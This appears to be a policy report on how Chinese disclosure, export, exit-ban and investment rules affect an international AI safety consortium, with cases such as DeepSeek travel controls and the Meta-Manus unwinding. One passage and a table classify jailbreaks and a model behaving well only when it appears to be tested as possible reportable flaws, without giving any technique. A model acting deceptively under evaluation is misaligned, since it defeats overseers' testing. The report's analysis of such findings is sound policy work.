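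The 2019 draft of the rules, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English, covered flaws in products, services and systems, while the final text refers to network products. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers looks more like a service. Its developer would still have to repair flaws as a network operator, but the two-day report and the overseas ban might not apply.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, comes closest to offering an official view. It wrote in January that AI safety risks take more complex forms than traditional cybersecurity risks and that existing management mechanisms do not fit them well. This supports treating model failures separately, but the institute was discussing AI safety in general, not interpreting the 2021 rules.

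AI companies face the same question when they decide which reports to reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examine AI vendors' policies on disclosing flaws and paying researchers who find them. They distinguish eligible from ineligible problems, and the categories they consider include jailbreaks, data poisoning and hallucinations. A Chinese developer could use similar distinctions in its own policy, but they would not bind the ministry.

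A dangerous capability is harder to call a vulnerability. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon may be working as its developer built it, without anyone breaking in. Deceptive behaviour, such as a model behaving well only when it appears to be under test, is a defect in a broad sense but does not by itself give an intruder access. The overseas ban probably covers neither, unless someone deliberately planted the behaviour as a hidden way into the system.

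| Finding | Most likely position under the 2021 rules | What a cautious company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw in its own downloadable software | Report within two days; telling foreign members before publication is risky | Wait until the fix is public |
| Flaw in one foreign member's product | May tell that member at once, but not the others | Tell the ministry on the same day |
| Jailbreak of a downloadable model | Arguable | Treat it as a vulnerability |
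| Jailbreak of a chatbot on its own servers | Probably outside the two-day duty and the overseas ban | Ask the ministry before sharing the prompts |
| Dangerous capability or deceptive behaviour | Probably outside the rules | Share the finding but withhold working attacks |

The right-hand column reflects how much discretion officials have. Scott and colleagues suggest that the rules may be deliberately vague so that the authorities can enforce them when convenient. A company loses little with its own government by reporting too much, but if it reports too little it risks being treated as Alibaba Cloud was, or worse.

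Suppose a Chinese developer finds a jailbreak that works on its own downloadable model and on the models of two American members. If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, it must report the flaw in its own model within two days. It may immediately warn each American company about that company's model, provided it says nothing about the other two models, but it can't tell the remaining members until the flaw is published. If jailbreaks don't count, the 2021 rules would let it send the prompt to everyone immediately.

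A clearer problem can arise when a developer tests whether its model can find weaknesses in other companies' software. If the model succeeds, the test records contain undisclosed, ordinary software vulnerabilities. The developer may report each one to the company that makes the product, but it may not send the full records to the consortium until those flaws are public. It could share the model's overall score in the meantime. Sharing the tool used in the test may separately require an export licence under the Catalogue.

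## Travel approval and exit bans for AI staff

A Chinese developer may have permission to share its test results but be unable to send abroad the researcher who produced them. According to press reports, AI staff may need approval to travel. They can also be placed under an exit ban, a formal order that stops a person from leaving China. The legal basis for exit bans is public, and since 15 September 2026 it has expressly covered people who break the rules on exporting technology.

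Travel approval and exit bans both depend on control of passports and borders. Song (2022) explains in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* that Chinese has separate terms for stopping a passport holder from leaving and for refusing someone a passport. Employers can also keep their staff's passports and return them only for approved trips.

### Controls on state employees

According to Human Rights Watch, most Chinese citizens can get an ordinary passport with an identity card under a system the police introduced in 2002, but people in Xinjiang and Tibetan areas never had access to it. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that more and more government employees had to hand in their passports for "safekeeping" and needed official approval to get them back. The practice had long applied to high-level officials but had spread to junior staff, including those at schools, universities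 and hospitals. The authorities say it prevents graft and leaks of state secrets.

Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens* includes BBC interviews with two people whose employers restricted travel. A civil servant in Anhui province who retired last year said his workplace collected employees' passports around 2018 and still had his. Employees had to explain why they wanted to travel, and visits to relatives were more likely to be approved than holidays. A man at a state-owned financial institution in Beijing said managers had told staff verbally that Japan was "definitely off-limits". Two interviews cannot establish a national pattern, but they suggest that restrictions depend heavily on the employer and that some rules are unwritten.

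For years, Beijing has also restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. An AI professor at a public university may therefore have needed approval to travel long before the current concern about AI. Reports since 2025 describe similar controls on employees of private companies.

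### How the controls reached private AI companies

#### Advice against visiting the United States

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the US. According to Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

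GZERO Media (2025) dates the Journal's report to Saturday 1 March. Taipei Times, which printed its account on Sunday 2 March, dates it to Friday 28 February. The difference may only reflect time zones, but 28 February is the better date because the Taipei Times account appeared first.

Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, warned executives in AI and other sensitive industries against visiting the US and its allies unless absolutely necessary, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. There was no formal ban. It is unknown how officials chose whom to warn, how many people they warned or what would happen to someone who ignored the advice.

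#### Passports at DeepSeek

On 14 March 2025, the technology news site The Information published Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, the article reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not go abroad without approval. Most of these employees worked in research and development.

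Some later articles give the wrong year for the controls at DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, says they began "earlier this year". But it also says staff began surrendering their passports shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came out in January 2025. The passport report therefore dates from March 2025.

It is less certain who ordered the passports confiscated. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says in one sentence that the government confiscated them and in another that High-Flyer did. The Decoder considered it unclear whether the order came from the company or the state. If it was company policy, other developers may not have done the same. The Decoder also found no figure for how many people were affected, though DeepSeek had only about 130 employees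 at the time and High-Flyer about 200.

#### Approval at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for overseas travel. Its anonymous sources said officials had already informed some startup founders, researchers and executives. Previously, some AI engineers at private companies had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval.

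Officials choose people by how important they consider them to the country, not just by seniority or employer, according to Bloomberg's sources. A junior engineer with rare knowledge of training methods could therefore be on the list while a senior sales executive at the same company is not, so a foreign partner cannot tell from job titles who needs approval.

Bloomberg could not establish how many staff the controls covered, how senior officials meant those staff to be, or which roles officials might add. It did not identify the agencies that grant approval. It asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, but that does not show that the ministry runs the system. The ministry did not respond, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment.

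The Next Web's account of the same report says that top researchers have to surrender their passports to their employers and that the controls might cover several thousand people. Bloomberg's more limited description, that approval is needed and the number of people affected is unknown, is safer to rely on.

#### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the authorities had extended travel approval requirements to direct relatives, such as spouses and children, of certain AI and chip executives. These relatives now needed Beijing's approval even for short trips, according to the report as carried by Business Standard, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The executives included prominent startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies, and officials considered their work paramount to state security.

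Two of the unnamed sources said government departments had already notified several people. The sources also said Beijing planned to add others over time, but they did not know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone already under travel approval. The families of restricted scientists and state executives already faced similar controls, so officials seem to be extending an old practice to a new group.

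Bloomberg does not explain why relatives need approval. A probable reason is that people are less likely to stay abroad if their spouse and children are in China. The rule could also affect safety work directly if an executive's spouse is a researcher.

### How much the reports establish

Dozens of news articles describe these controls, but most repeat original reporting by The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg, all of which relied on unnamed sources. Their reports span 19 months and agree on the general direction, so the whole story is unlikely to be mistaken. However, each describes a different measure: the Journal reported advice, The Information reported that a parent company held passports, and Bloomberg reported a state approval requirement at several firms. Bloomberg's sources are therefore the only evidence for the approval requirement, which matters most to a consortium.

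The legal basis for travel approval is also unclear. 宋 and 管 (2026) write in *841 号令深度解读*, a Han Kun commentary, that the State Council's new exit regulation does not create a general requirement to get approval before leaving the country, so travel approval must rest on something else. China's state secrets law requires people in posts that involve classified information to get approval before going abroad, and officials could lawfully control an AI researcher's travel by placing them in that category. It is unknown whether they have done so at private firms.

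### Exit bans under State Council Order No. 841

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, on 31 July. Most of its 19 articles cover topics that have little to do with AI, such as travel safety, visa fraud and agencies that handle visa paperwork. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven articles in Chinese and English.

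The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2013 already allowed officials to stop people from leaving China. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists criminal suspects, people serving sentences, people a court has barred over an unsettled civil case, and employers who owe wages. Human Rights Watch notes that the law also covers anyone who "may endanger national security or interests".

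Exit bans have become much more common in court records, according to figures from the rights group Safeguard Defenders, cited in the BBC article that Capital FM carried. The number of records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025. Bans appeared in about 0.23% of civil verdicts in 2019 and 7.3% in 2025. A record that mentions a ban need not impose one, and ordinary civil disputes have no connection with AI, so these figures are weak evidence about researchers.

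#### Article 2: warnings about dangerous destinations

Under Article 2, immigration officers must remind travellers to take care in high-risk countries. If a country is at the highest risk level, or serious threats to personal safety are frequent there, officers must "when necessary" try to dissuade people from going. The article bases these warnings on dangers such as war, crime, natural disasters and disease, and does not mention technology.

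Under Article 2, officers can try to dissuade a traveller, but the article does not let them turn back someone who insists on going. Article 2 should rarely affect a workshop unless the host country is at China's highest risk level. The official warnings must be public, so workshop organisers could check them before choosing a location.

#### Article 3: truthful and lawful reasons

Under Article 3, people applying to leave or enter China must give true and lawful reasons. Officials may question applicants and ask for documents or electronic data. If someone provides false papers or makes false statements, officials can refuse to issue travel documents or stop the person from leaving. Han Kun lists false papers and statements among the grounds the order adds to the 2013 law.

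Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials verify it. False letters can bring a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual and 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $7,000) for an organisation, according to the National Law Review. A consortium should therefore describe a workshop accurately. A researcher who told officials that a trip was a holiday and then attended a closed meeting about model security would give them a reason to stop the researcher's next trip.

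#### Article 4: breaking technology rules

Article 4 has three separate grounds for an exit ban.

| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or another body has verified the case | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
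| Breaking export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another responsible State Council department | Not stated |

The National Law Review confirms that the order sets no duration for exit bans on export-control grounds. Such a ban could last weeks or many years, and the order does not require a review after a set time. Some press summaries mention the three-year limit close to the technology ground, but the order's text does not connect them.

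MOFCOM can fine a company for an unlicensed export, and it can now also stop the people involved from leaving China. Because the exporter is usually a company, it is unclear how officials would decide which employees broke the rules. Those held responsible might include the engineer who uploaded the files, the manager who approved the upload and the founder who signed the membership agreement.

This ground for an exit ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security, but the words "other rules" leave open which violations count. Article 4 does not require a court or regulator to have penalised the person first, whereas a ban for illegal border crossing requires an earlier detention. A missed interim registration might count as a violation, but officials would still have to find that it could endanger China's security.

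Two grounds could apply to the same act. If a researcher handed restricted files to a foreign partner at a workshop in London, officials might treat this as illegal activity abroad, which carries a ban of up to three years, or as a violation of the technology trade rules, which has no stated maximum. The order does not explain how officials should choose between the two grounds.

Exit bans on the founders of the AI company Manus were reported in March 2026, before the order. CISTEC thinks Article 4 now provides a clear legal basis for such bans. A Taiwanese official cited in The Standard's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect*, a Reuters report, went further and said the order legalised border controls that previously had no legal foundation. This seems too strong, because the national security clause in the 2013 law was already broad enough to cover many such cases.

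#### Article 6: notice, and when officials may withhold it

The authority that imposes an exit ban must normally tell the person in writing. Under Article 6, the notice must give the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and explain how to challenge it. The authority may withhold the notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or a similar matter.

In technology cases the exception could easily become routine, because the ground concerns a danger to technological security. A person who received no notice would not know what to challenge. According to the BBC, citizens cannot look up whether they are under an exit ban, and those who receive no notice generally find out when they apply for travel documents or try to leave. A consortium could therefore learn of a ban only on the day its guest was due to fly.

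### The criticism and the official reply

*China: New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that Order No. 841 violates the right to leave one's country. Under international human rights law, a restriction on that right must be necessary, proportionate and no more restrictive than its purpose requires. Human Rights Watch objects to undefined terms in the order: "high-risk" and "when necessary" in Article 2, "lawful" in Article 3, and activities that endanger "national security or interests" in Article 4. It says the power in Article 6 to withhold notice violates due process, and it expects the order to chill academic freedom.

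The National Immigration Administration had defended the order a day earlier, in response to coverage by Reuters and the Financial Times. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), it said the order was not meant to restrict ordinary citizens and would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University added that Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so it does not target academic exchanges or normal business trips.

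The text supports the reply on several points. No article requires an ordinary traveller to obtain a new approval, and the technology ground does not apply to a researcher who has broken no rule. Human Rights Watch also simplifies Article 2, which reserves dissuasion for the most dangerous destinations and lists the kinds of danger that count. Its criticism of Articles 4 and 6 is harder to answer. The administration says officials will use their powers narrowly, but this is a statement of policy, and the wording would allow wider use.

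The professor also pointed out that other countries restrict travel for security reasons. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport if it suspects that the holder would endanger security, and the US can refuse one if the applicant's activities abroad would seriously damage national security or foreign policy. But the comparison omits an important difference between Article 4, which directly restricts a person's movement, and American export rules. According to the National Law Review, the American rules mainly regulate transfers of goods, software and technology, and cover dealings between people only when those dealings transfer technology.

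The reply's more important limit for AI staff is that it concerns only Order No. 841. The administration did not deny that named researchers need travel approval under some other arrangement. Bloomberg's reports can therefore be correct even if, as the administration said, the order does not affect normal travel.

It is too early to judge how officials will use Article 4. The National Law Review found no implementing rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said the outside world would learn how China applies its "wide remit" only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

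### Effects on conferences and careers

If travel approval works as Bloomberg describes, fewer senior Chinese researchers should appear at meetings abroad. There is little direct evidence of this so far. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, but there is no evidence that officials told him to.

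The clearest case of Chinese bodies discouraging attendance at a conference arose from US sanctions. NeurIPS, one of the world's leading AI research conferences, scheduled its 2026 meeting for Sydney in December. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook that linked to a US government database of sanctioned entities. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that sanctioned organisations, and those who collaborated with them, would apparently be unable to take part. The database includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

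The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the official umbrella body for China's scientific societies, condemned the policy and complained that the organisers had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). CAST also said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026).

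This dispute is much better documented than travel approval because the organisations spoke publicly under their own names. CAST withdrew funding, but this is not evidence that officials stopped anyone at the border, and a researcher with other funding could still have applied to go. The dispute also began with the organisers' attempt to comply with American sanctions. If Chinese attendance in Sydney fell, it would be hard to separate the effects of the sanctions, the boycott, the lost funding and travel approval.

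A safety consortium with American members could provoke the same reaction if its rules excluded sanctioned Chinese organisations. Chinese scientific bodies might then urge researchers to stay away from its workshops even if the government had approved their travel.

#### Retention and early departures

Bloomberg suggests that travel approval could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Engineers who want an international career may decide to leave before officials consider them important enough to restrict. This is plausible, since a talented graduate student can still go abroad freely but might not be able to after a few successful years at DeepSeek. However, Bloomberg presents this as a risk and gives no figures on departures.

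Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). This is an informed opinion, not a measurement of the controls' effect.

Existing migration figures don't settle the question either. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that figure isn't limited to people from China, and most of the period came before the first reports of controls at private Chinese AI companies. A useful test would compare how often Chinese researchers left private AI firms before and after May 2026, and whether they left earlier in their careers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and a few months of data would be too little for one.

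The number of refusals is also unknown. Travel approval is mainly a nuisance for a consortium if officials approve nearly every request within days, but it could exclude a Chinese member from the most valuable discussions if they refuse most trips to meet American competitors. The press reports are consistent with either possibility.

### A worked example with four invitations

Suppose a consortium holds a three-day workshop in Singapore on testing AI agents and invites four people connected with a Chinese laboratory.

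| Person invited | Probable position |
|---|---|
| A founder whom officials have told about the travel controls | Needs travel approval; the authority and the time limit are not public |
| A safety researcher whom nobody has notified | No known approval needed, though she may have to report the trip |
| A professor at a public university who advises the laboratory | May need the university's approval to get his passport back |
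| An engineer who earlier sent restricted model files abroad without a licence | Risks an exit ban under Article 4, possibly without notice |

The 2025 advice concerned the US and its allies, so moving the workshop from California to Singapore might have satisfied the officials who gave it. The move would not remove the need for the approval Bloomberg describes, which applies to overseas travel in general. The laboratory could send the safety researcher alone, but she may lack the founder's authority to agree on what the company will share.

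The foreign members could avoid travel approval by visiting China, but Article 5 lets China refuse entry to people on its sanctions lists. The article mentions only entry and travel documents, though Human Rights Watch reads it as also allowing exit bans on listed foreigners. Other laws allow China to stop foreigners from leaving, for example if they are criminal suspects.

The founder could also join by video, which requires no permission to leave China. A general discussion of testing methods should cause little difficulty, but showing the other participants unpublished training code on a shared screen could still be a technology export. The founder would need to settle that with MOFCOM before the call.

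## Foreign ownership, foreign capital and teams that move abroad

If members of a consortium jointly owned a laboratory, the Chinese member would need permission for the ownership as well as for its staff, data and technology. China has reviewed foreign investment for security risks under its current rules since 2021, and a State Council regulation has covered Chinese investment abroad since 1 July 2026. The best-known use of the foreign investment rules is the order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore before the sale.

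### The security review of foreign investment

The Foreign Investment Security Review Measures apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including new businesses, takeovers and share purchases on a stock exchange. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, sets out the procedure in *The Meta-Manus deal*. The parties must notify the authorities before they carry out an investment of either of these kinds:

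- an investment in the military and defence sectors, or near military facilities
- an investment that gives a foreigner actual control of a business in another sector important to national security, such as energy, finance, information technology and internet products, or "key technologies"

An AI developer could fall under information technology or key technologies. An investor has control if it owns more than half of a company's shares, if a smaller stake gives it enough votes to materially influence the board or shareholders, or if it can otherwise materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A Western company that held 10% of a Chinese laboratory and could veto its research plan might therefore have control.

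The NDRC and MOFCOM lead the review jointly, and an office at the NDRC handles the daily work.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Preliminary review | 15 working days |
| General review | 30 working days |
| Special review | 60 working days, longer in special circumstances |

A deal that goes through all three stages takes up to 105 working days, or about five months. The authorities can clear it, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, the authorities can order them to sell the shares or assets, or to restore the situation that existed before the deal.

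Zhou compares the system to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can also block deals on security grounds. Since 2018 the committee has been able to review some investments that do not give the investor control, if the target works with critical technology or sensitive personal data. A research company with Chinese and American shareholders could face a review in both countries.

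### Meta's purchase of Manus

In March 2025, Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report.

In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta announced in late December that it was buying the business for more than $2 billion. The South China Morning Post dates the acquisition to 29 December, while The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* dates its closing to early 2026.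 By either account, the deal was complete before Beijing prohibited it.

MOFCOM announced on 8 January that it was assessing Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also examined it. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. *Manus風波後 大陸發布對外投資嚴審新規防技術外洩*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, adds that the NDRC had first called both men to a meeting.

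These exit bans, known from press reports, came before Order No. 841, so they must have relied on older powers. They gave officials leverage over the sellers that they did not have over Meta. Even after a founder's company has left China, officials can stop him from leaving again if he goes back.

According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the NDRC's review office announced in a single line on 27 April that Chinese law did not allow the foreign takeover of Manus. The office told the parties to withdraw from the transaction. Fewer than 80 working days had passed since MOFCOM's announcement, so the review stayed within the usual time limits even if it began on the day of that announcement. Zhou believes this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the Measures.

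The order was not certain to work, because Meta had already built some of Manus's technology into its own products. Someone briefed on the thinking behind the statement told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind. The person thought the order was meant more as a warning against similar sales and as leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to The Decoder.

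But on 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It said it would delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. It attributed the step to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the result a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

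Beijing separated Manus from its American owner, Meta, in about three and a half months. The technology is harder to separate. Meta can return shares and delete files, but its engineers worked with Manus for months and will remember how it works. The end of the merger also does not automatically lift the founders' exit bans.

### The legal basis for reaching a Singapore company

The order contains no reasoning, so outsiders have to infer its legal basis. Because the office that runs the security review issued the decision, O'Melveny, an American law firm, concludes that the authorities relied mainly on the 2021 Measures. The statement did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. It referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity. O'Melveny reads that word as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore company to the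 Chinese business behind it.

Zhou calls this principle substance over form. He says regulators may treat a sale as foreign investment in a Chinese business if the core technology was developed in China, key staff remain closely tied to the country, or substantial data, research or operations are still there. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) came closest to giving official reasons when it wrote that the deal involved critical technology, data security and "complex capital restructuring". The last phrase presumably refers to the move to Singapore.

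Meta's spokesperson objected that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and said the company expected an appropriate resolution, according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Meta does not seem to have published a legal argument, but it could argue that the sale fell outside the Measures, which concern investment in China. By the time of the sale, Manus was a Singapore company that had closed its Chinese offices and sold mainly to customers abroad. If its only remaining tie to China was that its software had been written there, it is hard to say which Chinese business Meta was investing in.

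It is reasonable to worry that a company could otherwise escape the review by moving shortly before a sale, and many countries' regulators look past a company's formal structure. But the Manus order gives no reasons and sets no limit on the principle, so a founder cannot tell whether the deciding link was the place where engineers wrote the code, the founders' nationality, the data, or the short time between the move and the sale. A company that left China ten years ago might have some of the same links.

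Technology export control is a second possible basis, but a weaker one than some commentary suggests. Zhou writes that Manus legally needed permission to transfer its algorithms to Meta to the extent that they were restricted technology. But in December 2025 the Catalogue had no entry for general AI agents, and the ministries did not propose one until October 2026. The investment review let the authorities act without first showing that Manus's technology was on a list.

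The uncertainty may matter more to founders than the legal argument. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as saying, "If you start in China, you stay in China." He overstates it a little, since Beijing blocked a sale to a leading American competitor and has not tried to bring back every Chinese company in Singapore.

### The outbound investment rules of 2026

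Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's 34-article regulation on outbound investment. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) announced it on 1 June, and it took effect on 1 July. According to UDN, the State Council adopted it on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC's order on the Manus deal, so the order cannot have prompted it. Commentators often present the regulation as a response to Manus, and the dispute over the deal, already three months old by 17 April, may have influenced the text.

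China previously regulated outbound investment mainly through ministry rules and lesser documents, which the new regulation outranks. Officials told the state press that the older rules no longer met practical needs at a time of greater geopolitical risk, according to the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, whose *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the regulation and the officials' answers.

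#### Which investments the rules cover

Article 2 of the *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, in Xinhua's English version, defines outbound investment as contributing assets or equity, or providing finance, guarantees or similar support, to obtain ownership, control, management rights or "other related rights and interests" in a foreign business or asset. The article sets no minimum stake, so a Chinese developer that acquired 5% of a foreign research company in exchange for money, chips or model weights would probably be making an outbound investment.

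The rules apply to companies, other organisations and individual residents in China, including a founder who sets up a holding company in Singapore. The NDRC and MOFCOM still have to write the detailed rules for individuals. Tracking People's Daily assumes that the rules also cover foreign-owned companies in China. If so, the Beijing subsidiary of a Western consortium member might have to follow them when it invests abroad.

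Routing the investment through another territory would do little to avoid the regulation. Article 32 applies the regulation by analogy to investments in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Article 33 extends it to reinvestment of assets from an earlier outbound investment, such as a purchase by a developer's Singapore subsidiary.

#### Sending engineers, giving guidance and arranging training

Article 13 is the most important provision for a research partnership. A company investing abroad may not export prohibited technology, goods, services or related data, and it needs permission to export restricted ones. The article then lists ways of transferring technology through people, quoted here in translation.

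| Wording of Article 13 | A possible case in a joint laboratory |
|---|---|
| "cross-border dispatch of technical personnel" | The developer lends an engineer to the laboratory for three months |
| "organizing personnel to work in other countries" | A whole research team moves there |
| "cross-border provision of technical guidance" | An engineer in Hangzhou explains training code by video |
| "arranging cross-border training of personnel" | The laboratory's staff take a course from the developer's experts |

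Article 13 forbids a company to use postings, calls or courses to transfer prohibited technology, or to transfer restricted technology without permission. It does not forbid these activities themselves, so it allows an engineer to work in a foreign laboratory if he brings no controlled technology with him. That can be difficult to prove, because he takes his knowledge with him.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*, says the article closes a perceived gap by making clear that technology export covers more than formal licences and sales of intellectual property. This is more a clarification than a new control, because the older regulations on technology trade already counted transfers through investment, cooperation and technical services as exports. But an engineer's employer can no longer easily claim that a posting falls outside those regulations.

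The Wall Street Journal suggested that Article 13 could become the first legal basis for limiting Chinese AI engineers' work abroad, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, *중국, 내달부터 대외투자 신규 규정 시행···제재 보복 구체화·AI 기술 유출 차단*. The wording of Article 13 supports this only in part, because it covers what investors do in the course of an outbound investment. An engineer who resigns and takes a job in California would not be covered unless he also invests there. He would still have to obey the Catalogue and any travel controls.

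Article 13 also depends on lists in other rules. Those lists restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, for example, so an engineer sent to teach a foreign laboratory how to build such a tool could need a licence. Most training methods for large models are not yet restricted. Once the ministries finish revising the Catalogue, Article 13 will apply to any training methods on the new list without being amended.

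#### A security review for investments going out

Article 15 provides for a security review of overseas investments that affect or may affect national security. The NDRC and MOFCOM, the State Council's investment and commerce departments, conduct the review with other departments and can also review a later transfer or disposal of the assets and rights involved. The regulation sets no time limit for the review and does not specify which investments the parties must report.

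Article 15 is relevant to a case like Manus because it gives the authorities power over later transfers. According to Morrison Foerster, they may now review deals and restructurings that take place entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered. If founders resident in China owned shares in a Singapore company, officials could treat the sale of those shares as the disposal of an overseas investment. They would then not need to argue that the foreign buyer was investing in China.

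According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, Shi Xiaoli, a trade law specialist at China University of Political Science and Law, told Global Times that the regulation makes "Singapore washing" illegal. The term means moving a company's headquarters to Singapore to take American money. Kyunghyang Shinmun links her comment to Article 13, but no article forbids such a move outright. A company with no controlled technology could still relocate if it completed the required filings and passed the security review.

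#### Penalties

The fines are low. A company that makes a prohibited investment must stop, sell its stake and give up any illegal gains. If it refuses, it faces a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested, and the managers responsible face fines of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000). The translation in Tracking People's Daily gives the company's fine as 5% to 10%, but the Chinese text printed next to it uses the per-thousand sign (‰).

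A company that skips a required approval or filing risks a fine of 0.1% to 0.5% of its investment, rising to 0.5% to 1% if it does not correct the violation. On a $50 million share of a joint laboratory, the lower range would be $50,000 to $250,000. Losing the ability to invest would harm a large developer more than the fine. The authorities can refuse a company's applications for up to three years, or ban it from outbound investment for one to three years. If national security is in danger, they can also order a company that ignores a security review decision to sell its stake.

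### Approval for American capital

Beijing has reportedly also begun to restrict American investment in AI companies that stay in China. Bloomberg reported on 24 April 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that regulators including the NDRC had told several private technology firms to reject American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. According to Reuters, the firms included Moonshot AI and StepFun, which develop large models.

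Reuters first reported that regulators had told ByteDance about similar restrictions, then corrected this to say that they had "decided on" them. ByteDance may therefore not have received any instruction to follow.

All of this comes from a press report. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed it. The NDRC, MOFCOM and the three companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, according to The Edge Singapore, which carried the original article.

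If the report is accurate, the requirement goes beyond the published rules. A venture capital fund that buys 3% of Moonshot and gets no special rights would not normally control the company, so the 2021 Measures would not require a notification. An instruction to seek approval anyway would be an unpublished direction of the kind that companies would be unwise to ignore. Western members of a consortium that offered to fund a Chinese laboratory in exchange for a small stake might encounter the requirement without warning.

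The Edge Singapore connects the report to another restriction, on Hong Kong listings by "red chips", Chinese businesses whose parent company is incorporated abroad. Foreign investors in Chinese start-ups have often relied on such listings to sell their shares. Together the two measures would make it harder for foreign investors to put money into Chinese AI companies and to take it out.

### Do American rules push start-ups out of China?

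Beijing argues, with some justification, that American investment rules push Chinese start-ups to relocate. Zhou explains that a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems. A Chinese AI company that wants American money therefore has a reason to become a foreign company, at least formally.

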